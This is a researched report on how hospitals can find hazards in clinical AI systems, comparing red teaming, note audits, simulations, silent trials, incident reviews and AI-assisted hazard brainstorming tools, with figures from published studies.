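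The organisers tried the requests again two to four months later. Of the 37 failures they could retest, 27 happened again on the same model, counting a request once for each model on which participants had reported it. GPT-4o repeated 12 of its 17 failures but showed only 4 of the 14 that participants had found in other models. A ward therefore can't assume that a failure in one product will occur in another, or that it will still occur after an update. Balazadeh and colleagues hope that the types of failure will stay useful longer than the individual requests. That seems plausible, because a clinician who knows that models can focus on a misleading detail can look out for this in any product.

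The organisers also warn that their results can't show how common harmful responses are, since groups did not record the adequate ones. Participants used ChatGPT more than the other models, so they reported more of its failures.

The same caution applies to larger exercises. In a US military medicine exercise in autumn 2024, more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular language models for two uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot (DefenseScoop, 2025). They reported over 800 possible biases and vulnerabilities, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). That total depends heavily on how many people search and for how long.

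Red teaming has since become an established method in medicine. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review from 2026, found it in seven of the studies it covered and describes it as particularly valuable for finding new kinds of failure. In some recent tests, clinicians write the cases in advance instead of reacting to each answer. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from February 2026, describes a test that included 300 short scenarios written by physicians, as well as real discharge summaries to which researchers had added one false recommendation. The models did not reliably spot false claims written in familiar clinical language. If a colleague has already made a mistake in the notes, the model may therefore pass it on, a hazard that a demo with a clean record would not show.

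Fixed cases are easier to repeat on the next version of a model. But physicians who write them in advance cannot follow up a surprising answer the way the man who tested a system with facial tattoos did.

### Checking ordinary notes sentence by sentence

A hospital that wants to know how often a system fails needs a sample of ordinary cases. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that writes medical notes from consultation transcripts. An early version of GPT-4 wrote notes for 25 mock primary care consultations under each of 18 set-ups, producing 450 notes.

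Fifty doctors reviewed the notes in CREOLA, software the team built for the purpose. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled any disagreements. The doctors labelled a sentence a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and marked relevant statements that the note left out. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

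| Error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The average note had about 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% meant about four hallucinated sentences for every ten notes. This rate can't be compared directly with the 20.1% from Stanford, which is a share of whole responses to requests that people had designed to be difficult.

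The doctors labelled fewer errors as hallucinations than as omissions, but a larger share of the hallucinations were major. Almost a third of the hallucinations contradicted what somebody had said in the consultation. These contradictions mostly appeared in the plan, which sets out what patients and colleagues should do next, so readers should be most careful there. A doctor who tried the program on one or two patients would probably not notice this pattern.

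Because every set-up used the same consultations, the team could also see what each change did. Major errors increased when the model had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, even though this sounds like a sensible precaution. Compared with a set-up without this step, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Other changes helped. One of the best set-ups produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

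Twenty-five mock consultations can't include many rare conditions, and real patients may be harder to follow than people playing a part. The team was testing its own product, so it had an interest in good results. The doctors compared each note with the transcript, so they would not have counted errors already in the transcript, such as a drug name that the speech recognition software got wrong. A red team that suspected such errors could have looked for them.

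### Why a good demo proves little

Presenters naturally choose examples that work. Suppose a seller shows three infected babies and the sepsis alarm gives an early warning for each. If the babies had been chosen at random, the published figure of 47% implies that this would happen only about one time in ten (0.47³ ≈ 0.10). But the seller can choose three successes every time. Also, when the alarm misses an infected baby, nothing happens on the screen. This makes the danger of false reassurance especially easy to leave out of a demo, even for a presenter who isn't trying to hide it.

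Even honestly chosen examples may be too easy. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that a model can answer simple questions acceptably but give unsafe answers to complex ones. It recommends test cases with incomplete or conflicting information and cases where the patient has several illnesses. Clinicians are well placed to supply such cases if the organisers let them.

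A short demo will also miss most rare errors. If a share *p* of notes contains a major hallucination, the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes contain none is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

One of the best set-ups in the CREOLA study produced one major hallucination in 25 notes, so *p* might be about 4%. The table shows how often a demo would look perfect at that rate. The last column gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect demo, meaning the rate at which one demo in 20 would look perfect.

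| Notes in the demo | Chance of no major hallucination if *p* is 4% | Highest error rate still compatible with a perfect demo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 45% |
| 25 | 36% | 11% |
| 100 | 2% | 3% |

Five good notes are therefore very weak evidence that major errors are rare. They would be normal for a program that makes a major error in one note out of 25, and possible for one that makes major errors in almost half its notes. At the lower rate, a clinic with 100 consultations a day would get about four notes with major errors daily.

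Even when an error appears, the audience may not notice it. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education* cites a study in which more than 13% of open-ended answers contained hallucinations, although they seemed coherent and confident. Chang and colleagues found that inappropriate responses tended to be subtle and took a long time to check. A reviewer had to look up a real reference to discover that it did not support the advice, and few people do that during a live demonstration.

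Users of Moore and colleagues' tool marked what they expected the model to find before they saw its answer. As a similar precaution, doctors could read a consultation and write down the three things the note must include before reading the program's version. This would make a missing allergy easier to notice, because they would be checking the note against their own list. The researchers did not test the marking step separately, so its effect is uncertain.

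Trying the system also leaves out most of the conditions of a normal working day. The CREOLA doctors had a transcript to consult, and their task was to find errors. A family doctor may have to approve a note from memory while the next patient is in the room, and by the twentieth note of the day she may no longer expect to find errors.

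## Which hazards appear only in simulated or real work?

A family doctor approving her twentieth note of the day is under pressures that a demo rarely includes. Organisations can recreate some of these pressures in two ways without putting patients at risk. In a simulation, staff act out their work with the new system, often in their usual rooms, with a mannequin or an actor as the patient. In a silent trial, the system processes data from real patients as it arrives, but nobody caring for them sees the output. The shadow mode of the Dutch sepsis alarm is an example of a silent trial.

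The table shows what each method could add to a demo of that alarm.

| What a demo leaves out | Simulation with staff | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | How long the physician takes to reach the baby | Whether the alarm would sound before doctors suspect an infection |
| Handovers | Whether the night nurse tells the day nurse about an alarm | Nothing, because staff have no alarm to mention |
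| Equipment | Whether staff can hear the alarm from the next room | Whether the monitor readings reach the model every day |
| Competing tasks | What the physician does when two alarms sound at once | How often two alarms would sound at once |

Neither simulations nor silent trials show how a physician responds to the alarm when a real baby is ill. Simulations use real staff but invented patients, and silent trials use real patients while the staff work as if the system did not exist.

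### Rehearsals in a new building

Hospitals have often used simulation to test new buildings, and this work shows what rehearsal can add to planning. *Prevent Safety Threats in New Construction through Integration of Simulation and FMEA* (Colman, Stone and colleagues, 2019) describes a six-storey outpatient centre for children in Atlanta. The organisers spent 12 months evaluating how its clinics would work and three months on simulations, which ended a month before the opening. Staff acted out 31 scenarios of about 20 minutes each, from routine visits to emergencies. After each one, participants and observers named the "latent safety threats" they had noticed, weaknesses that could later contribute to harm. Managers and clinical leaders then scored the threats using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

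Rehearsals at 15 clinics revealed 334 threats, 36 of which were given the highest priority. Earlier planning had covered what to do if a child suddenly became very ill, but the rehearsals exposed new problems with calling for help and fetching equipment. Some examination rooms were too small for children with a breathing tube in the neck, who usually came with several carers. The hand sanitiser hung at a height that met legal requirements, but children could get it into their mouths.

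The planners could have found the room sizes and the height of the dispensers on a drawing. People noticed the consequences during the rehearsals, because somebody had to get a family into the room. Colman and colleagues describe this as the difference between work as planners imagine it and work as staff do it.

The total of 334 also reflects the effort of 150 participants and 151 observers. No other group searched the same building without a simulation, so we can't tell how many of the threats staff would have found in a long meeting. Staff may also overlook problems they have grown used to, so *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* recommends inviting outside experts.

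### Three stages at a helipad

Holmes, Chipman and colleagues (2022), in *A Simulation Systems Testing Program Using HFMEA Methodology*, report separate counts for discussion and simulation. Before a hospital in Maine opened a helipad, they looked for threats to patients in three stages:

1. A team from several professions drew a process map and talked through the transfer of a patient from the helipad. They identified 15 threats.
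2. Staff tested communication and travel routes in a low-fidelity simulation, which makes little attempt to look real. This added 7 threats.
3. Staff tested the threats already identified in a more realistic, high-fidelity simulation. This added 9 threats.

Discussion, in the first stage, found almost half of the 31 threats, and simulation found 16 that the discussion had missed, but these counts don't show which method works better. The team planned each stage from the results of the one before, so the simulations started with the most obvious threats already on the list. The later stages also tested proposed fixes, which could remove problems or create new ones. The second stage covered only communication and routes.

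However, the study shows that a team that stopped after the discussion would have missed 16 of the threats, and might have discovered some of them only after the helipad opened.

### Bad advice at the bedside

Simulations with an AI system can show how people respond to its mistakes. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that were presented as an AI system's recommendations but that the researchers had made up, and the doctor could change the prescription. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low.

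Doctors said they would stop the AI from giving its recommended doses in 83% of the unsafe cases and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through. If asking for a senior colleague's opinion also counts as a safeguard, the 83% rises to 92%. But that help may come late when one physician covers two wards at night, and junior doctors asked for it much more often than senior ones.

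The simulation also revealed two hazards that a demo of the screen would probably have missed. In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors gave in and accepted the unsafe doses. The researchers also tracked the gaze of 19 doctors, who looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe but did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart. A hospital therefore might not be able to rely on the explanations to expose bad advice.

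The 83% figure is a poor guide to what would happen on a real ward. The doctors had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. A third of the advice was unsafe, which probably kept the doctors more alert than months of good advice would.

In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) had twelve experienced paediatric diabetes specialists each lead a team in a simulated emergency, treating a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. They could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4, an older model, to which the researchers had added current guidelines. On a scale from −3 to +3, the specialists rated the chatbot +1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability.

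The chatbot reproduced the guidelines correctly, so it might have done well in a demo. But during the emergency, the team had to enter precise data, pick out the useful parts of long answers and check them when they had the least time. The chatbot also could not determine whether a surprisingly low potassium reading was real or came from a damaged blood sample. Monzani and colleagues conclude that it increased the specialists' mental load. They base this on observation and interviews, as no team treated the same case without the chatbot for comparison.

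### A capable model and an ordinary user

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study of the public, found the largest gap between a model's performance and its usefulness. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they normally would.

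| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. The conversations show that this was partly because users often left out details the model needed and did not always adopt its correct suggestions. A red team that typed in complete scenarios would have found the models impressive and missed both problems.

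The researchers also had a language model play the patient, but these simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fail. An organisation that simulates its staff to save money may therefore miss failures that real staff would reveal. All three models are now out of date, and the participants were not ill, so the percentages may not apply to patients using a current chatbot. The study still gives a strong reason to test a system with the people who will use it.

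### Running the system in silence

A silent trial can reveal faults unrelated to users. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022, *The silent trial*) developed a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on images from its original data. In a silent trial on new patients at the same hospital, its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

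The main cause turned out to be the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and the two sets looked different even after the same processing. When the team saved the new images as JPEG files, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. After retraining, the model reached an AUC of 0.91 in a second silent trial.

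A surgeon could hardly have foreseen this fault from a workflow diagram. A model card that named the file format might have helped, but only if the reader also knew which format the hospital's scanners produced. A demo using the developers' own images would have hidden the fault.

Data can also fail to arrive. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) followed a model that predicts a gut infection patients catch in hospital. The system that fed it live data failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and a problem with the admissions data feed delayed some processing for weeks. A similar failure in the sepsis alarm would be dangerous because the alarm would stay silent, just as it does for a healthy baby, and staff might not notice that readings had stopped reaching the model.

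But a silent trial can't show whether staff trust the system too much. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that hid the AI's output from radiologists. The team used the results to prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires. Because radiologists couldn't see the output, the trial carried no risk of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. But it also couldn't measure how much of this bias there would be once they saw the output.

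*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials and 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025, which differed widely in how researchers described and justified them. A hospital told that a product has "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask what the trial measured. According to *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), a silent trial can test the alarm threshold and the fit with the workflow, as well as accuracy. For the sepsis alarm, researchers could use a silent trial to count the alarms per night at each threshold, then run a simulation to test whether two nurses can cope with that number.

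### What AI Consult revealed in use

Some hazards appeared only when clinicians began relying on a system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, which uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. AI Consult shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. About half of the clinicians saw its output, and for the rest it ran silently.

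Clinicians who saw the output made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But Penda had to solve several problems first.

| When the problem appeared | Problem | Penda's response |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Acknowledging a red alert made the tool check notes the clinician hadn't finished, which led to more red alerts | Stopped acknowledgements from setting off a check |
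| Testing before launch | Advice came as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, when the clinician had often already explained the plan | Ran the check as soon as the clinician finished each part of the notes |
| Watching clinicians at work | Many simultaneous requests made the tool slow | Rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average |
| Talking to clinicians during the rollout | Some wrote their notes later, after the patient had collected the medicine | Coached them to write notes during the visit |

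The slowness did not appear in testing because it depended on how many people used the tool at once. A silent trial across all the clinics might have shown it, but a simulation in one room would not. Penda could have found the habit of late notes by watching clinicians before it built anything.

Comparison with the silent half of the study, in which clinicians could not see the alerts, also showed that the alerts made little difference at first. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. After technical improvements and coaching, the figure fell to 20% for clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% for the others. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Over 20 patients, a difference of that size would add more than an hour, which could delay care for people in the waiting room.

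Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. They fall into three groups:

- In six cases, the tool raised alerts that might have prevented harm if the clinician had seen or followed them. In three of these, the alerts were hidden because the clinician was in the silent group.
- In three cases, the clinician had access to the tool but it failed to suggest a safer course. For example, it did not prevent the use of a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.
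- In three cases, the tool could not have helped because the notes were too limited or the patient left early.

Two of the patients in the first group died. One was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts were not reliably visible at that stage. A test of the model's answers would miss the hazard that clinicians may not see accurate advice.

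None of the 12 reports described harm caused by the tool's advice. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found treatment errors in roughly half of them, so the reports can have captured only a tiny share of what went wrong. Staff could also report bad advice only if they realised it was bad, and one clinician commented that the tool "can mislead". OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

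### Could an earlier exercise have shown these failures?

Recorded failures can be used to check what each artefact might have helped experts foresee. The most detailed set comes from Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They gave a language model the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England and asked it to find problems with their medicines. An experienced clinician judged its answers. The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, but its answer was completely right for only 130 of the 277.

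The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five categories. The last column of the table is inferred, because nobody has tried these artefacts on this system.

| Type of failure | Number | Example | Artefact that might have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting too confidently on uncertain information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because it interacts with a painkiller, without consulting the specialist | A control diagram that includes the specialist |
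| Applying standard rules to an unusual patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped | A vignette about a frail patient, or hands-on use with a doctor's own difficult cases |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a mistake, when the patient needed both to make up the dose | Hands-on use by a pharmacist |
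| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Mistaking a brand of heart medicine for an opioid | A review of sampled output |
| Choosing an unsafe order of steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before discussing a replacement | A workflow diagram with the guide word "early" |

Only 25 of the failures (14%) were factual errors. Most of the others required knowledge of patients, colleagues or the order of treatment. Domain experts have this knowledge, and several artefacts could help them apply it. But it is much easier to match an artefact to a known failure than to use it to predict one, since a pharmacist looking at a diagram might have thought of many other problems first.

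The developers had anticipated two of the mistakes. They told the model that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate and that it should consider whether a patient was near the end of life, but it still made both kinds of mistake. A workshop could have listed these hazards, and the developers could have marked them as solved. Only a check of the model's output would have shown that the instructions had not worked.

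The setting may have exaggerated some failures. The records contained no free-text notes, which might have explained a doctor's decisions, and the instructions pushed the model to recommend specific actions. Other failures may have gone unnoticed, because only one clinician judged the answers, and that clinician saw them while reviewing each patient. Normand and colleagues estimate that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. They did not test how a busy family doctor would respond to the advice.

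The same kind of inference suggests that diagrams could have helped experts notice Penda's problems earlier. A control diagram would prompt them to ask what happens if a red alert never reaches the clinician. A workflow diagram could show that some clinicians write their notes after the patient has left, but only if the person who drew it had watched clinicians work rather than relied on the official procedure.

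A stricter test would record the experts' predictions before the simulation. *A Methodology for Validating Safety Heuristics Using Clinical Simulations* describes such a test for health record software, in which a specialist inspects the screens and predicts the errors people will make, and a simulation then shows which errors clinicians make. Researchers could test artefacts the same way by giving one group of nurses a card and another a diagram, asking each group to list the hazards it expects, and comparing the lists with what happens in a simulation.

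### Using failures in the next exercise

Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where surgeons discuss cases that went badly, without assigning blame, to find out what should change. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose similar reviews for errors and near misses involving AI. The clinician who reports a case records the system's input and output, what a safe output would have been and how somebody noticed the problem. Reviewers then describe the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on care and the corrective action.

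In one example, an AI system helps with a repeat prescription for methotrexate, which patients with some conditions must take weekly because daily doses can be fatal. The medication history is incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere suggests that the patient takes the drug every day. The system accepts this and recommends a dangerous dose. The corrective actions include a pharmacist's review and an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug.

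A record like this could be reused in several later exercises. The trigger could become a workshop question, such as "What if the outside record is wrong?" The whole case could become a vignette with the ending left blank, and the original input could be used to test the next version of the system. In a simulation, an actor could hand the misleading bottle to a nurse while another patient needs her attention, to see whether the pharmacist's review catches the mistake on a busy day.

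The framework is largely untested. Mui and colleagues applied it to five illustrative cases, and two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications. But the cases were short and clear, and the clinicians' initials match those of two co-authors, who would have known the categories well. Reviewers at another hospital, with missing logs and conflicting accounts, would probably agree less often.

Reviews also depend on somebody noticing that the AI might have contributed to an incident. If a baby with sepsis gets antibiotics too late, the staff may blame the delay on a busy night. They would have reason to report it as an AI failure only if somebody later asked whether the alarm's silence had reassured the physician.

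## Do AI-written risk suggestions help experts or steer them?

Within minutes of reading a description of a hospital's AI system, a language model can suggest hundreds of hazards before any incident occurs, such as a silent alarm that reassures a physician. Experts who read the list may learn of hazards they would have missed. They may also spend all their time checking the list and never consider what could go wrong in their own ward.

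### How AHA! turns a description into a list of harms

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, built a tool that fills in a grid. For the sepsis alarm, it would work like this:

1. Somebody describes the system and how the hospital will use it.
2. A language model lists the stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses the system or feels its effects, such as the physician, the night nurse and the parents. A person then corrects the list.
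3. Somebody chooses the AI behaviours to consider, such as a false alarm or a missed infection, happening once or repeatedly.
4. The tool crosses every stakeholder with every behaviour and writes an unfinished vignette for each cell. For the night nurse and a missed infection, it might read: "You are a night nurse. The system finds no sepsis in a baby who has it. You may be harmed because..."
5. Crowd workers, whom the researchers pay online for short tasks, finish the sentence. So does a language model.

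Buçinca and colleagues had 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, suggest possible harms from five hypothetical AI systems, one of which diagnosed disease. The researchers rejected only 7% of the 4,113 suggestions as nonsense or as not really harms. But a suggestion passed if it made sense and fitted the system, and nobody judged how likely the harm was.

Crowd workers and GPT-3 each suggested about 8 kinds of harm per stakeholder for the disease system, and their combined answers covered 11. Some of this gain probably came from having twice as many answers, but the study did not test this by collecting twice as many from either source alone.

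The grid covers only errors by the AI, so it has no cell for a correct alarm that a physician dismisses. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that harm can also come from a system that works as intended. Repeated errors produced much the same harms as single ones, perhaps because the wording of the vignettes hardly changed between the two. Ward staff worried about habits that form over months would therefore need to ask about them separately.

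### Suggestions from past incidents

Other tools start from failures that have already happened. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) adds suggestions to the software in which people write instructions for a language model. It compares the wording of the instructions with more than 3,000 reports in the AI Incident Database. If it finds similar reports, it makes a warning symbol more prominent and lets the user open them. A language model then suggests possible uses, the people each use might affect and the harms they might suffer. The user can edit all of these suggestions.

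In the researchers' made-up example, a teacher called Rosa wants AI feedback on her students' essays. Farsight finds news reports for her, but they are mostly about students who cheat, which is a different problem. She gets more from the two-word prompt "increased labor?", which makes her realise that checking the feedback could take longer than marking the essays herself.

The symbol could also mislead. It depends on reported incidents, so it may stay neutral for a tool whose failures the press never reports. A user could take the neutral symbol as a sign of safety, as a physician might with a silent sepsis alarm.

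Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people at a technology company, half of them software engineers. After using it, participants were better at identifying harms on their own, which suggests that the tool taught them something. However, the participants were people who build AI prototypes, not experts in a particular workplace.

RiskLens, a tool from Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, chooses from 2,034 past incidents by comparing features as well as wording. Its first version used eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The score for an incident is:

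score = σ(Σ *β*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + *β*ₜ*s* + *b*)

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident share feature *i* and 0 if they don't, and *s* measures how similar their descriptions are. The weights *β* and the constant *b* come from training, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. RiskLens shows the five incidents with the highest scores, and a language model explains how something similar could happen with the new product.

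The weights affect what an expert sees. Type of technology had the largest weight (1.18), followed by field of use (1.06), so the sepsis alarm would tend to match other prediction tools in hospitals. An unanswered alarm in a factory control room might be more instructive, but it would score lower because it comes from another field. A later version added 13 features, including the way the system failed, but that feature had less than half the weight of field of use (0.36 against 0.82).

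GPT-4o rated the choices made by the first version of RiskLens above those of a simpler text search in 212 of 246 comparisons. However, GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings that RiskLens learned from, so the test partly measured whether GPT-4o's verdicts were consistent with its own earlier ratings. A human check of 50 comparisons matched GPT-4o's verdict in 86% of them.

The 21 students and researchers who tried RiskLens questioned whether some incidents applied to their product. One said a warning about missing consent would not matter to a company that already had consent. A nurse could similarly object to an incident from another hospital, because she knows her ward's safeguards.

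### Ten workshops with and without AI

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams with and without AI suggestions. In ten workshops in summer 2025, 54 people in teams of four to seven listed benefits, risks and mitigations. Six teams considered a companion chatbot that offers emotional support, and four considered a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates organs for transplant. Half of the teams for each system could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

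Five people rated every entry. The researchers recruited these raters online from workers in law or AI engineering. The table shows the number of entries and the average ratings of the risks.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
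| All entries | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Plausibility of risks (out of 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (out of 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI listed more risks, and raters found those risks more plausible and more severe. For the kidney system, the two teams with AI listed only four more risks than the two without. They listed fewer per person, because they had 14 members in total and the other teams had 11. Raters found their risks more specific to the system, but the plausibility and severity ratings did not differ significantly. The paper's text gives 22% more entries for the kidney teams with AI, but the counts in its table give 41%. Three-quarters of the extra entries were mitigations.

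Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. This is plausible, but the study can't show what would happen with experts, because it did not recruit transplant specialists as participants or raters. Most people in the kidney teams came from computing, AI or data science. A transplant nurse might have rejected many of the suggestions, quickly made a vague one specific, or disagreed with the raters about which risks were plausible.

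The workshops show more about how people use suggestions. In an earlier version, the AI posted an idea every few minutes, which participants found intrusive and "patronising". The final version responded only when asked, and could give a short hint, refine an idea, group similar ideas or find related incidents. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Teams mostly used it when they had run out of ideas or time, and many valued it more for sorting notes than for thinking of risks.

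Participants liked the real incidents, such as cases of romance fraud involving chatbots, because they made risks concrete. The researchers noticed that people tended to name broader and longer-term risks than the AI, whose suggestions focused on what the model might do wrong. On a ward, nurses' suggestions and the AI's could complement each other, since nurses have a better knowledge of the work.

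The chatbot teams that had AI suggestions ended up less anxious about the system and more willing to recommend it, even though they had listed more risks. This should worry anyone who runs a hazard workshop. The teams had also listed more than twice as many benefits, which may partly explain the result. An organiser who is looking for hazards could switch off the suggestions for benefits.

### Does structure help more than a blank page?

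Govers and colleagues also varied the method of brainstorming. Some teams started with a blank canvas. Others used a Futures Wheel, which has the spread of the system at its centre and three rings of consequences around it, each following from the ring inside it. The rest used Empathy Mapping, in which a team picks a person and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels.

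| Method, for risks of the chatbot | Plausibility (out of 5) | Severity (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank canvas | 3.72 | 3.34 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 3.40 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 3.46 |
| Empathy Mapping | 4.03 | 3.61 |

Only Empathy Mapping did clearly better than the blank canvas, although the paper describes a clear advantage for structured methods. Plausibility fell with each ring of the Futures Wheel, as one would expect, because each ring adds another event that has to happen. Each method had only two chatbot workshops, one with AI and one without, so a single talkative or well-informed group could account for much of the difference. In the kidney workshops, which had no blank canvas, the first ring of the Futures Wheel produced more severe risks than Empathy Mapping.

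### Four language models and a radiotherapy system

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) involved people who knew the system being studied, the Radiation Planning Assistant. This web-based system outlines tumours and organs on a scan and plans the radiation treatment. In two earlier failure mode and effects analyses (FMEA), experts had found 68 possible failures in one of its functions and 290 in a wider part of the work.

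The new team included three medical physicists, three software developers and some quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the system. Each member chose one of four language models and questioned it in their own way, for example by giving it the user manual. The team then reviewed the results together.

| What happened to the suggestions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
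| Rejected as not meaningful or not relevant | 44 | 23% |
| Removed as duplicates | 67 | 35% |
| Kept as new failures | 79 | 42% |
| Total | 190 | 100% |

Most of the 79 were minor, and only three had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold for high risk. All three were about responsibility: staff skip a check because they assume the software has done it, everybody leaves the check to somebody else, or nobody has the job of checking the outlines. These are failures in how staff work, so the models did not suggest only technical faults.

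It is debatable how new they were, because an earlier analysis had already listed the omission of necessary checks. Nair and colleagues count the skipped check as new because it came from confusion over roles, whereas the earlier omission came from too much trust in the automated plan. But a hospital might well have prevented both with the same rule.

Two groups of users in South Africa reviewed only the ten highest-scoring of the 79 failures. They agreed that staff who believed the system had "already checked everything" could become complacent, but said that the clear duties of physicists and oncologists at their centres made a skipped check less likely. They thought the wrong person was unlikely to approve a prescription, but were concerned that somebody might export the wrong plan.

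The study had no comparison team that spent the same time searching without a model. New people might have found new failures anyway. In Shebl's antibiotic study, two groups each listed 33 failures that the other had missed. The experts also steered the models with their questions, so the experts deserve some of the credit for the answers.

The reviewers may also have rejected a useful suggestion, "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions". It is vague as an FMEA entry, but it describes a junior nurse who is afraid to contradict a senior physician. A facilitator could have asked when this might happen before rejecting it.

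### Suggestions that experts have already reviewed

A tool can also reuse hazards that people found elsewhere. In *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026) reduced 728 entries from ten earlier analyses to 419 distinct failures. Their toolkit, i-SART, arranges these by treatment step, so a physicist can look up failures that worried colleagues at other hospitals. Users can add failures, and submitted 14 during the study, including scheduling two kinds of radiotherapy for the same patient on the same day.

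The toolkit also has an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that suggests ways to prevent a failure and gives examples of incidents. The developers examined its answers to seven questions in detail and rated all seven only partly correct. When they asked what to do if nobody reports that a patient has a pacemaker, it sensibly recommended checklists and an alert in the patient's record, but cited the wrong sections of a safety guideline. In other answers, it embellished the incidents. One of the main reasons for showing incidents to experts is that they really happened, and embellishment undermines this.

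In a survey, 51 radiotherapy professionals from 11 countries gave the toolkit a median of 4 out of 5 for usefulness in managing risk. They gave opinions but did not search for hazards, so the survey doesn't show whether the 419 ready-made failures would help a team find more hazards or lead it to assume the work was already done.

### Why experts should do their own scoring

Language models have been less reliable at judging hazards than at suggesting them. For the 79 radiotherapy failures, the models' average risk score was 110 and the experts' was 36, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. The models' ranking of the failures was also almost unrelated to the experts'. The concordance index was 0.53, which Nair and colleagues call modest agreement, though chance would produce 0.5.

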